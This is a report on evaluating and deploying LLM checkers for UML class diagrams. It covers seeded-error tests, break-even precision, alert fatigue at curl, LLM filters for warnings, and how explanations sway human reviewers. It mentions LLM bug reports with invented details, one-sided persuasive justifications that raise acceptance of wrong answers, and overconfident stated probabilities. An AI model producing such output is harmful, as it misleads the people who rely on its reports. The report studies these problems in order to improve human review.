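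*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) warns of the same gap in its collection of flawed scientific papers. An author's admission or a retraction notice supports each listed error, but the papers may contain other errors that nobody has recorded. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of LLM agents that review code, puts correct reports of unlisted defects in a separate category. Someone testing a model checker can do the same by having a person review every flag that the answer key marks as false.

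Seeded errors need checking too. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. A few invalid ones can distort the result considerably. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty circuits were equivalent to the correct versions and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six made up half of the faults the LLMs had appeared to miss.

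It also has to be possible to find the error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, seeded 145 errors into research papers and made sure that evidence against each one remained in the paper. In a class diagram, this means seeding a wrong multiplicity only where the specification determines the right one. The "place" end in the garage diagram qualifies because sentence 6 puts each service in a specific garage. The specification is less clear about how many parts a repair can involve, and two careful modellers might disagree.

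An LLM can do some of the judging, but its mistakes then affect the measurement. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used an LLM to decide whether a review of a research paper had identified a seeded error. In a trial, it recognised only 87% of the cases where their own reviewing system had succeeded. It almost never credited a review with finding an error that wasn't there, so such a judge makes recall look lower than it is. *CR-Bench-v2* reports that LLM judges differ in strictness, so two checkers should be compared using the same judge.

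### Seeded errors and natural ones

Even a carefully verified seeded error may be easier to find than one that a modeller makes by accident. The best comparison comes from Mahmud, who had seeded and natural faults for the same 42 circuit designs. Each seeded fault changed a single operator, while the natural faults came from LLMs' failed attempts to write the circuit. Twelve LLM reviewers each judged every design, and in total they missed 9 of 504 seeded faults and 28 of 504 natural ones.

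Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a natural fault is harder to notice because it is in code that an LLM wrote to look right. A modelling error may be hard to notice for a similar reason. Someone who misunderstands how garages and services relate will probably choose names and multiplicities that fit the misunderstanding, so nothing in the diagram looks odd.

The reviewers wrongly rejected about the same share of correct designs in both tests (22% and 21%), which is expected because those designs were identical. So when a model checker is tested on seeded errors, their realism affects its recall but not its false-flag rate.

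Other studies found much larger gaps, though with weaker comparisons. Teo and colleagues' system found more than 70% of the most serious contradictions that an LLM had inserted into AI conference papers. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it found 16% under a strict standard for matching the stated reason and 26% under a looser one. But most of the withdrawn papers were about theoretical mathematics and physics, and the system was designed for machine learning papers. The seeded errors may also have been easier to spot, as human raters found that 34% of a sample didn't fit the surrounding sentences.

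*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports an even steeper drop for code review. The best LLM's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.85 on seeded bugs and 0.07 on real ones. The drop is weak evidence about seeding itself, because the two sets differed in other ways. The seeded changes had a median length of five lines and the real ones 117. A program also labelled the real bugs by treating whatever the later fix changed as the bug, but such fixes often tidy up unrelated code. One of the researchers works for a company that sells a code review tool.

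Recall on natural errors is also low in *CR-Bench-v2*, where the best agents caught about a third of the known defects. A checker with good precision can still miss most defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, made useful comments 78% of the time but caught only 8% of the known defects.

Seeded errors aren't always easy to find, either. The two LLMs that Alharbi tested found only 12% of the 145 errors, and 22% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims. Both were older open-weight LLMs, while the best system in Nguyen and colleagues' test found 72% of the seeded errors. Recall also varied greatly with the kind of error. With the ordinary prompt, one of Alharbi's LLMs found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither found any cases where the text reversed the direction of a trend. Overall recall therefore depends on how many errors of each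 kind the tester seeds.

This matters for the garage checker because its test had only three kinds of error. Real class diagrams contain many more. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (Liang, Liang and Wang, 2026) compared diagrams by three LLMs with experts' diagrams of the same systems. The LLMs left out classes, associations and inheritance, added redundant associations, and confused associations with compositions. GPT-4 produced only 28 of the 47 core classes. Since the garage checker can't flag missing classes, its recall on all the errors in such a diagram would be well below 68%.

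When Shimangaud and colleagues seeded confusions between associations and compositions, they only turned associations into compositions. Liang and colleagues rate the opposite mistake as more serious, because a diagram that shows a composition as an association no longer shows that the parts belong to the whole and share its lifetime.

Their list is only a rough guide to what human modellers get wrong. They studied three systems, used LLMs that are now old, and treated the experts' diagrams as the standard, so a legitimate alternative could count as a mistake. But it is a reminder to choose seeded errors based on what goes wrong in practice, not just on what the checker can handle.

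Lower recall also reduces precision, because there are fewer correct flags for the same number of false ones. If the garage checker found only 34% of natural errors, half its measured recall, its precision at a base rate of 5% would be 80% instead of 89%. If its false-flag rate were also 1.6%, its precision would be about 53%.

### Larger specifications and other LLMs

The false-flag rate was measured on 30 specifications that averaged 285 words, with diagrams of about six classes. A specification for an industrial system can be hundreds of times longer. A longer text gives the code more sentences to match with the wrong element, and a wrong match caused one of the two false flags. Shimangaud and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to large specifications.

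Length can make a whole-diagram check less accurate. When MCeT ran this check on a case more than twice as long as the average, the LLM reported that the diagram lacked a step for when the pilot is not in control, although the step was there. The garage checker's sentence pairs make this mistake less likely, but the code still has to find the right sentences.

Changing the LLM can change the result just as much. In Ahmed and colleagues' trial on eight diagrams, the precision of the complete MCeT procedure ranged from 57% with GPT-4o-mini to 88% with DeepSeek-R1. The garage checker's figures come from GPT-4o alone, so a builder who replaces the LLM should repeat the measurement.

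### Making a prediction for one team

A team can avoid many of these problems by testing the checker on its own diagrams. Old versions may contain natural errors, and comparing an early draft with the approved diagram shows what people changed. Someone has to confirm that each change corrected an error, because modellers also rename and rearrange things that were right. Otherwise the test will have the same flaw as Kumar and colleagues' labels.

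The team also needs a base rate of errors. Two people could check a random sample of elements against the specification, without seeing the checker's results, and settle their disagreements afterwards. The sample should come from the stage where the team plans to use the checker, because a first draft will have more errors than a diagram awaiting approval.

Suppose they check 200 elements and find ten errors. The estimated base rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 9%. With the garage checker's recall and false-flag rate, the predicted precision is 89%, but the uncertainty about the base rate alone gives a range from 79% to 94%. If the false-flag rate is really 1.6%, the lower end of that range falls to about 51%.

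## Deciding which flags to show and how much review they cost

A team may expect 89% of its flags to be right, or perhaps only 51%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much time a correct flag saves and how much a false one wastes.

### When a flag is worth showing

OpenAI's code reviewer is an LLM that comments on proposed changes to a program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how they decide which comments it should make. They compare the expected benefit of a comment with its expected costs. For a flag that has a probability p of being right, the calculation is:

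net value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

- **S** is the saving from catching a real error now instead of later.
- **V** is the cost of verifying the flag, which the reviewer pays whether or not the flag is right.
- **F** is the additional cost of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary change to the diagram or less trust in the next flag.

The flag is worth showing if the net value is above zero. Setting the net value to zero and collecting the terms with p gives p × (S + F) = V + F, so:

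break-even precision = (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose, for illustration, that verifying a flag takes three minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. If a caught error saves 30 minutes, the break-even precision is 8/35, or 23%, so flags are worth showing even if three out of four are wrong. If a caught error saves only ten minutes, the break-even precision rises to 8/15, or 53%.

When an error matters less than the time it takes to verify the flag, the break-even precision is above 100%, so even a flag that is certainly right isn't worth showing. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. A similar example in modeling might be a clumsy name for an association end in a sketch that nobody will turn into code.

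How much a flag saves also depends on when it appears. In the garage diagram, a wrong multiplicity at the "provides" end takes seconds to correct before anyone generates code from it. Once the software has overwritten service records, the same error could take days to fix. But the flag saves very little if a colleague would catch the error in a review the next day. A tool could therefore use different thresholds for different kinds of element and different stages of a project.

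A rough estimate of S can also show whether a team needs to measure precision more exactly. On diagrams where 1% of elements are wrong, the garage checker's test results are compatible with a precision of 60% or 30%. If a caught error saves 30 minutes, both figures are above the break-even precision, and the team can show the flags. If it saves 10 minutes, only 60% is above break-even, so the team should test the checker on more diagrams before showing them.

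### Why average precision can mislead

A builder often has to choose between a shorter and a longer list of flags. MCeT, the checker for sequence diagrams, can show all the flags from its three checks or only those that remain after its cross-check. A third option is to show only the flags from its most precise check, which looks for each requirement in the diagram. The table uses the counts that Ahmed and colleagues published for 76 diagrams and the same assumed times of three and five minutes.

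| Flags shown | Total | False | Precision of the whole list | Precision of the added flags | Review time per diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement check only | 885 | 121 | 86% | – | 43 minutes |
| All checks, after the cross-check | 1,155 | 217 | 81% | 64% | 60 minutes |
| All checks, without the cross-check | 1,524 | 428 | 72% | 43% | 88 minutes |

Turning off the cross-check adds 369 flags, of which 158 (43%) are correct. The decision to show them should depend on this marginal precision, because the other 1,155 flags appear either way.

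If a caught error saves 30 minutes, the extra flags' 43% precision is well above the break-even precision of 23%, and showing them saves a net 34 minutes or so per diagram. If a caught error saves only ten minutes, the break-even precision rises to 53%, and the extra flags waste about eight minutes per diagram. A builder who looked only at the average precision of 72% would show the extra flags in both cases, because 72% is above both thresholds. The extra flags break even when a caught error saves about 14 minutes.

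Chance could have shifted the 43% by about five percentage points either way, or more if flags on the same diagram tend to be right or wrong together. A shift of five points wouldn't change either decision.

Ahmed and colleagues' advice fits this calculation. They recommend the full list for safety-critical systems, where a missed error has serious consequences, and the shorter list for exploratory projects.

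However, the calculation probably overstates the benefit of the extra flags, because some of them duplicate other flags. Of the 158 correct ones, 62 concerned problems that experienced engineers had also reported, but these 62 raised the number of such problems MCeT found by only four, from 88 to 92. Some repetition is useful, since an engineer's broad complaint can cover several specific faults. Even if the other 58 flags saved no time, the extra flags would still save a net total of about 11 minutes per diagram when a caught error saves 30 minutes.

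Some false flags are useful, though. One specification says that the autopilot should engage only when the pilot selects it, and elsewhere that it should engage when the pilot selects the "engage switch". The diagram represented this correctly with one message, but MCeT treated the two sentences as separate requirements and flagged one as missing. Ahmed and colleagues point out that such a flag can help the user find vague wording in the requirements.

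A builder can also calculate marginal precision for smaller groups of flags. Among the flags that MCeT's cross-check removed, those from the whole-diagram check were right 54% of the time and those from the diagram-atom check 40%. The garage checker's flags would naturally be grouped into multiplicities, inheritance and so on, since both of its known false flags concerned multiplicities. Small groups need more test data, though. The whole-diagram group had only 65 flags, too few to distinguish its 54% from a break-even precision of 53%.

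### Why OpenAI put precision first

Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that people stop using a safety tool that is slow or noisy, even when it works. They also found that they could adjust this balance by changing the instructions, which ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Projects can set their own instructions.

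Inside OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. More than 80% of outside users' reactions to comments are positive.

These figures show that developers find many of the comments useful, but they don't measure precision, because people can accept a wrong comment or ignore a correct one. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and the people who react may not be typical. The company also didn't publish a comparison with a noisier version in daily use, which would show whether developers actually abandon it.

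The formula can still account for the concern about trust. If a false alarm makes a modeller ignore a later correct flag, F has to include the value of that flag. In the MCeT example with a saving of 30 minutes, the extra flags stop being worthwhile once F exceeds about 17 minutes. One missed error for every two false alarms would raise F from 5 minutes to 20, which is past that limit.

Some checkers should give up some precision to catch more mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms when they use automated checks to train a code-writing LLM, because no person has to read those warnings.

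### What happens when there are too many flags

The formula treats each flag separately, but reviewers have limited time. At curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, flags have arrived faster than people could check them. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

In 2019 the curl project began offering rewards for reports of security flaws, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports identified a real vulnerability. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, so the maintainers had to check more than 20 reports to find each one, up from about seven. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, blamed reports full of details invented by LLMs and people who exaggerated minor findings. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

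Assessing one of these reports could take anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven people on the security team (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). The team was then receiving three or four reports a week.

By April 2026, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, but the workload kept growing because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Better reports also take longer to process (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*), so higher precision can come with a higher V.

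The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) reports that they used the time to review waiting contributions, return to neglected parts of the code and fill gaps in the documentation. Verifying flags takes up time that reviewers would otherwise spend on other work.

The pause didn't solve the problem. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026, that about ten reports a day were coming in and that sorting them took up most of a week. The project then moved all low- and medium-severity reports to its public issue tracker. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but hopes more people will share it.

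In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the curl project 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one e-mail. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classified 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining one was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

The precision of this list is 91% if any real problem counts, but 11% if only vulnerabilities do. The second figure is low partly because the project had recently made its criteria for vulnerabilities stricter. But many of the bugs were theoretical problems that no user had run into, so fixing them had little benefit. Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if the findings remain this trivial. A model checker could have the same problem if most of its flags concern real but unimportant differences from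 the specification.

The curl figures don't apply directly to modelling, where a reviewer may need only to compare one element with one sentence. But reports from other fields also describe people who stop examining alerts individually when there are too many. Hospital software, for example, warns clinicians about possible mistakes in treatment. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, note that hospitals sometimes switch off rules that cause too many false alerts, and that clinicians may ignore the alerts that remain.

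Computer security analysts use similar shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts suppress whole categories of alert or look only at those the software rates as severe, and can then miss real attacks. In one large operation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. A modeller tired of false flags on multiplicities might likewise turn off all multiplicity checks and lose the correct flags too.

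It's better for the builder to rank the flags than to leave reviewers to find their own shortcuts. If time is short, the flags with the highest expected value per minute of review should come first. For example, a reviewer with 35 minutes per diagram could verify all the flags from MCeT's requirement check, but not the whole list.

The hospital study suggests that a good score can help with ranking. Hauskrecht and colleagues' software scored treatment decisions by how unusual they were for patients in a similar condition, and a panel of 15 experts judged 222 of the resulting alerts. The share of true alerts ranged from 25% to 66%, depending on the type of decision and the strength of the alert, and was highest for the most unusual decisions. The garage checker has no tested score of this kind. The share of "yes" votes is an obvious candidate, but a builder would have to test whether flags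 with more "yes" votes are right more often.

### Filters that also hide real errors

A builder can have an LLM remove the flags that are probably false instead of ranking them. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. They used 433 warnings from Tencent's own analysis tool, which looks for bugs in programs without running them. Of these warnings, 105 pointed to real bugs and 328 were false.

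Simply asking an LLM about each warning worked poorly. GPT-4o filtered out 45% of the false warnings but also 34% of the real bugs. The best method first used ordinary program analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the suspected bug. LLM agents then judged whether those conditions could occur. Depending on the LLM, this filtered out 94–98% of the false warnings but also 12–25% of the real bugs.

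That trade is worthwhile if it saves enough review time. In interviews, Tencent's developers and reviewers said that checking a warning takes about ten minutes, and that a second person spends another ten on any warning the first person considers false. The table applies those times to two versions of the best filter. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| | No filter | Filter using Claude Opus 4 | Filter using GPT-4o |
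|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs shown | 105 | 92 | 79 |
| False warnings shown | 328 | 20 | 7 |
| Total review time | 127 hours | 22 hours | 16 hours |

The filter with Claude Opus 4 saves about 105 hours but loses 13 real bugs, or about eight hours saved per lost bug. It is worthwhile if the average lost bug would cause less than eight hours of extra work. All the bugs were of types that can crash a program or corrupt its data, so some could cause far more.

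The warnings GPT-4o keeps are real 93% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Opus 4. But using GPT-4o instead saves only about six more hours of review and misses another 13 bugs. Saving roughly half an hour per missed bug isn't worthwhile for most software.

Du and colleagues conclude that the filter isn't reliable enough to replace people entirely, because companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of the real bugs. They suggest using it in place of one of the two rounds of review. If it replaced the second round, Tencent would save about 55 hours on these 433 warnings, and a person would still check every warning once.

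The study used LLMs that are no longer current, so newer ones may discard fewer real bugs. It also covered only three types of bug and left out warnings for which information about the code was missing. Filtering an LLM's flags may be harder than filtering Tencent's warnings, which came from fixed rules. An LLM that checks another LLM's flags may share the biases that caused the mistakes, as Agarwal points out.

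A model checker could keep the filtered-out flags in a separate list that the modeller can open when needed. These flags would take no review time until someone looked at them, and the team could occasionally check a sample to estimate how many real errors the filter was hiding.

Another way to reduce reviewers' work is to make each flag quicker to check. Du and colleagues report that an LLM's explanation cuts the time for checking a warning from about ten minutes to three, although they don't describe a timed comparison. In the earlier example, with a saving of 30 minutes and a false-alarm penalty of five minutes, this would lower the break-even precision from 43% to 23%. MCeT's extra flags, which have a precision of 43%, would then be clearly worthwhile instead of barely breaking even.

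### Checking during modelling or overnight

The cost of running the LLM doesn't affect whether to show a flag, because the team has already paid it by the time the flag exists. It does affect whether to run the check at all. Shimangaud and colleagues' checker cost about 42 cents per element with all questions sent at once and 13 cents with one question at a time. If these costs are typical, the price of finding one error rises steeply as errors become rarer:

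| Share of elements that are wrong | Correct flags per 1,000 elements | Cost per correct flag, all questions at once | Cost per correct flag, one question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 136 | $3 | $1 |
| 5% | 34 | $12 | $4 |
| 1% | 6.8 | $61 | $19 |

If an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, catching an error that would take 30 minutes to fix later saves $30. That makes it worth finding for $12 but not for $61. These prices are for an older LLM, and using a different one or asking fewer questions per element could change them considerably. The Tencent filters cost at most 12 cents per warning.

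Shimangaud and colleagues propose using their checker to give warnings inside a modelling tool and to validate a model offline. They report that it takes 18 seconds to one minute per element, which is fast enough to run in the background while the modeller works on something else.

For a whole diagram, a builder may be able to get most of the speed at the lower price. The cheaper method took almost 25 minutes for 14 elements because it asked one question at a time. A tool could instead check many elements in parallel, still asking the questions about each element one by one and stopping when the vote is decided. Each element took less than two minutes on average, so the whole check might take only a few minutes if the LLM service accepts enough requests at once. Shimangaud and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

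In Ahmed and colleagues' trial on eight diagrams, MCeT's full procedure took four and a half minutes per diagram with GPT-4o, compared with half a minute for the whole-diagram check. With DeepSeek-R1, an LLM that reasons at length before answering, the full procedure took 77 minutes. Precision was 88% with DeepSeek-R1 and 84% with GPT-4o, but eight diagrams are too few to show that the difference is real. A check that takes over an hour has to run overnight or while the diagram is waiting for approval.

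An overnight run can also use more computing time to improve its results. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's code reviewer caught many of the known serious problems even with a small reasoning budget, and that a larger budget mainly reduced false alarms. A modelling tool could run a quick check in the background and a more thorough one at night, then withdraw any flags that the second check doesn't support.

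If a tool waits until morning to show a flag, the modeller may have forgotten why an association looks the way it does, which makes the flag slower to verify, and colleagues may already have built on the error. But a flag that appears too early can concern something the modeller was about to change anyway. The garage checker avoids one such case by skipping association ends that have no multiplicity yet. A tool could also wait until the modeller has moved on to another part of the diagram.

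OpenAI's engineers have their code reviewed at natural stopping points. Many request a review before they share a change, and every change gets an automatic review when they submit it for approval. Similarly, a modeller could request a check while drawing and get an automatic check before sending the diagram to a colleague.

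## What to show the reviewer with each flag

The time it takes to verify a flag, and the chance of judging it correctly, depend partly on what the tool shows with it. A flag can have six parts:

| Part | The reviewer's question |
|---|---|
| Element | Where in the diagram is the possible error? |
| Contradicting sentence | What in the specification conflicts with it? |
| Reason | Why do the two conflict? |
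| Kind of error | What sort of mistake would this be? |
| Proposed fix | What should I change if the flag is right? |
| Confidence level | How likely is the flag to be right? |

The garage checker already lists each misaligned element with the sentences that contradict it. The answers that Shimangaud and colleagues print also include a reason, which a tool could display. The fix and the confidence level would have to be added.

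### A complete flag and a poor one

Suppose again that the modeller has put an asterisk instead of a 1 at the "place" end of the association between Service and Garage. Here are two invented flags for this error:

| | Poor flag | Complete flag |
|---|---|---|
| Element | Association between Service and Garage | "place" end of this association, multiplicity * |
| Meaning of the diagram | – | A service can take place in any number of garages. |
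| Specification | "See requirements" | Sentence 6: "each service happens in a specific garage" |
| Reason | The cardinality is inconsistent with domain semantics and may compromise data integrity. | The diagram allows several garages for one service. Sentence 6 mentions only one. |
| Why the flag may be false | – | "A specific garage" may not rule out a second one, for example if a car is moved during a repair. |
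| Kind of error | Semantic issue | Wrong multiplicity |
| Proposed fix | Review this association | Change * to 1, or keep * |
| Confidence | 94% | 36 of the last 40 flags like this one were right |

Both flags are right, but the poor one takes longer to verify. The reviewer has to work out which end of the association it refers to and then search all six sentences for the conflict. Its reason doesn't help because it would fit almost any association. The complete flag also puts the diagram's meaning into words, which the checker's templates can already do.

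### Quoted evidence and persuasive reasons

A reviewer can find sentence 6 in the specification and compare it with the diagram without relying on the LLM. The LLM's reason is less dependable, because an LLM can explain a false flag just as fluently. If this difference matters in practice, people should catch more mistakes when they are shown the source text than when they are shown an LLM's argument.

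*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 online participants. Each judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another could open three paragraphs selected by a keyword search, and the third could open only an LLM's explanation.

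| | Full article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups made different mistakes. People with the LLM's explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with the paragraphs, who rejected more right answers.

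The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of explanations. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but they had prompted that LLM to justify the answer it was given. The experiment also showed the reason instead of the sentence, while a modelling tool would show both. Still, a checker's reason will be similarly one-sided if the LLM is asked for its verdict first.

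A more capable LLM may not solve the problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested how well the justifications of seven LLMs helped raters to tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger and better-trained LLMs gave more right answers, but their justifications were no more helpful, and were often less helpful when the answers were wrong. Rephrasing the justifications or adding calibrated expressions of confidence made no difference, but adding relevant outside information helped. Most of the raters were themselves LLMs, though a smaller study with people supported the results.

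Reviewers may not notice when an explanation fails to help them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet they became more confident. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles before and after seeing an AI's label and explanation. When the AI was wrong, their agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%. Their confidence rose whether the AI was right or wrong.

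Showing evidence doesn't guarantee that people will use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in an LLM's answers about research papers to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the LLM less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they didn't rely on the LLM significantly less. Time pressure may be one reason, as several participants made few changes to its text.

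A genuine quotation can also mislead. The garage checker raised one of its two false flags because it compared an association with a sentence about a different association. A tool should therefore show the sentences around the quotation and let the reviewer open the specification at the quotation. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with the full text did best when an answer drew on several parts of an article, although their lead over people with the paragraphs could be due to chance. If the LLM chooses the quotation, ordinary code should confirm that the words occur in the specification.

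### Arguments for and against the flag

The complete garage flag includes a reason why it might be false. Two experiments suggest that this could help, though neither is strong evidence.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 high school graduates to judge an LLM's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. They chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, so that people would have to depend on the explanation. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

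| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The LLM's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

People accepted the most wrong answers when they saw only an argument for the answer, and the fewest when they saw both sides. But the largest gap between groups was 11 percentage points, and chance alone could produce a gap of 14 because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

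Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was 47% with no explanation, 44% with a one-sided argument and 41% with arguments for both sides. They conclude that one-sided explanations increase false trust, although the share was higher with no explanation. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but the increase in right answers accepted was larger.

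Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran a larger experiment with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They first guessed alone and then questioned an LLM that they knew was usually but not always right. The LLM's own guess was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants read LLM-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

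The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the LLM alone. But when the LLM's guess was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

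In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested another kind of help, a list of LLM-written questions to look into. The 106 participants each worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw an LLM's answer, and half also got the list. The list didn't help, as the two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time. A builder who wants reviewers to check a flag shouldn't assume that an LLM-written checklist will get them to do so.

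Reviewers of a class diagram are better placed than these participants because they can usually understand both the sentence and the element. They may therefore gain less from a counterargument, which also takes time to read. Including one makes most sense for kinds of flag that are often false. For the garage checker, those are probably flags about multiplicities.

### Keeping the reason plain

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out an LLM's reasoning. The researchers chose arithmetic, factual and logic problems for which all six versions reached the right answer, then put one error into some of them. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in six versions of one problem.

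| Layout | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Seeded error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without separate reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several lines of reasoning | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

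Plain steps did best at both tasks, but slightly more people preferred the version that began with a plan. Asking reviewers which layout they like is therefore a poor way to choose one. The false-alarm figures of 7.7% and 20.8% are unreliable because they probably represent two people out of 26 and five out of 24. The gap between plain steps and a plan in locating errors is much larger, but some of it may come from differences in the versions' length and wording.

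For a flag, plain steps might look like this:

1. The diagram allows a service to take place in several garages.
2. According to sentence 6, each service happens in "a specific garage".
3. More than one garage would therefore contradict sentence 6.

A reason can also leave out a premise it depends on. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and LLMs find a missing premise harder to detect than an inconsistency or an invented fact. The garage checker's other false flag, about the number of hypotheses in the board game, depended on the unstated premise that a class diagram should show changes over time. A builder could ask the LLM to write down the premises behind its reason. An experienced modeller who saw the premise about class diagrams would probably reject it at once.

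Mahmud's audit of code reviews showed that the reason given for a correct flag can be wrong even when it is clear, so the reviewer should see the quoted sentence before the reason.

### Does an easy fix make a false flag easier to accept?

A reviewer who agrees with a flag still has to correct the diagram. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies how much it helps to put the repair next to the warning. Its tool monitors an LLM data-analysis agent and warns the user about suspicious steps. The user can click "Why this warning?" to see the evidence, or "Revise" to choose from several suggested repairs.

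Fifteen people, in three groups of five, each had two data analysis tasks. One group used MUSE. The second had warnings from the same detection method but had to make repairs without MUSE's controls, often in a separate editor. The third had only the agent's raw output.

The MUSE group resolved an average of 2.8 warnings per person (about 14 of 36 in total), compared with 0.8 in the second group (about four of 39). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but other features of MUSE, such as help with checking results, may have contributed.

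The study doesn't show how many of the resolved warnings were right. Both groups succeeded at nine of their ten tasks, so the additional repairs had no visible effect on success, but there was little room for improvement.

The kind of warning mattered too. Participants requested seven revisions after warnings about how the agent had tested its results, such as relying on a single split of the data. After warnings about the meaning of the data, they revised only two steps and asked about one more. Chen and colleagues suggest that people act on warnings with an obvious fix and leave those that require deeper knowledge. In a class diagram, reviewers might change a flagged multiplicity with one click but put off a question about inheritance.

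If so, an easy fix could also make false flags easier to accept. Suppose 16 of 25 flags are right and nine are false. If a repair button raises the share of flags people act on from 10% to 39%, as in the MUSE study, and people act on right and false flags equally often, the button leads to about five more corrected errors and three more damaged elements. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers become less careful when the fix takes one click.

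An error introduced by acting on a false flag can also be hard to find later. The change makes the diagram match the checker's misreading, so the next check will probably mark the element as aligned.

A builder can reduce this risk by making it just as easy to keep the element as to change it. The button could also state the consequence, such as "Each service takes place in exactly one garage", instead of "Apply fix". A third option could let the reviewer mark the specification as wrong, since either side of a contradiction could be mistaken. The LLM should propose the fix in a separate query after the checker has reached its verdict, because Jin and Chen found that asking for the verdict and the fix together often led to more false flags.

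### When to trust a displayed percentage

A confidence level is calibrated if it matches how often the checker is right, so that 80% of the flags marked "80%" point to real errors. The simplest way to get a percentage is to ask the LLM, but recent studies give little reason to trust the answer.

Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that LLMs were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 LLMs on 200 questions, and the most accurate LLM wasn't the best calibrated. Several LLMs scored worse for their stated confidence than a calibrated random guesser would. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), three LLMs consistently overestimated the chance that their code was secure. Letting code skip review when an LLM is more than 80%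 confident that it's secure would therefore let insecure code through.

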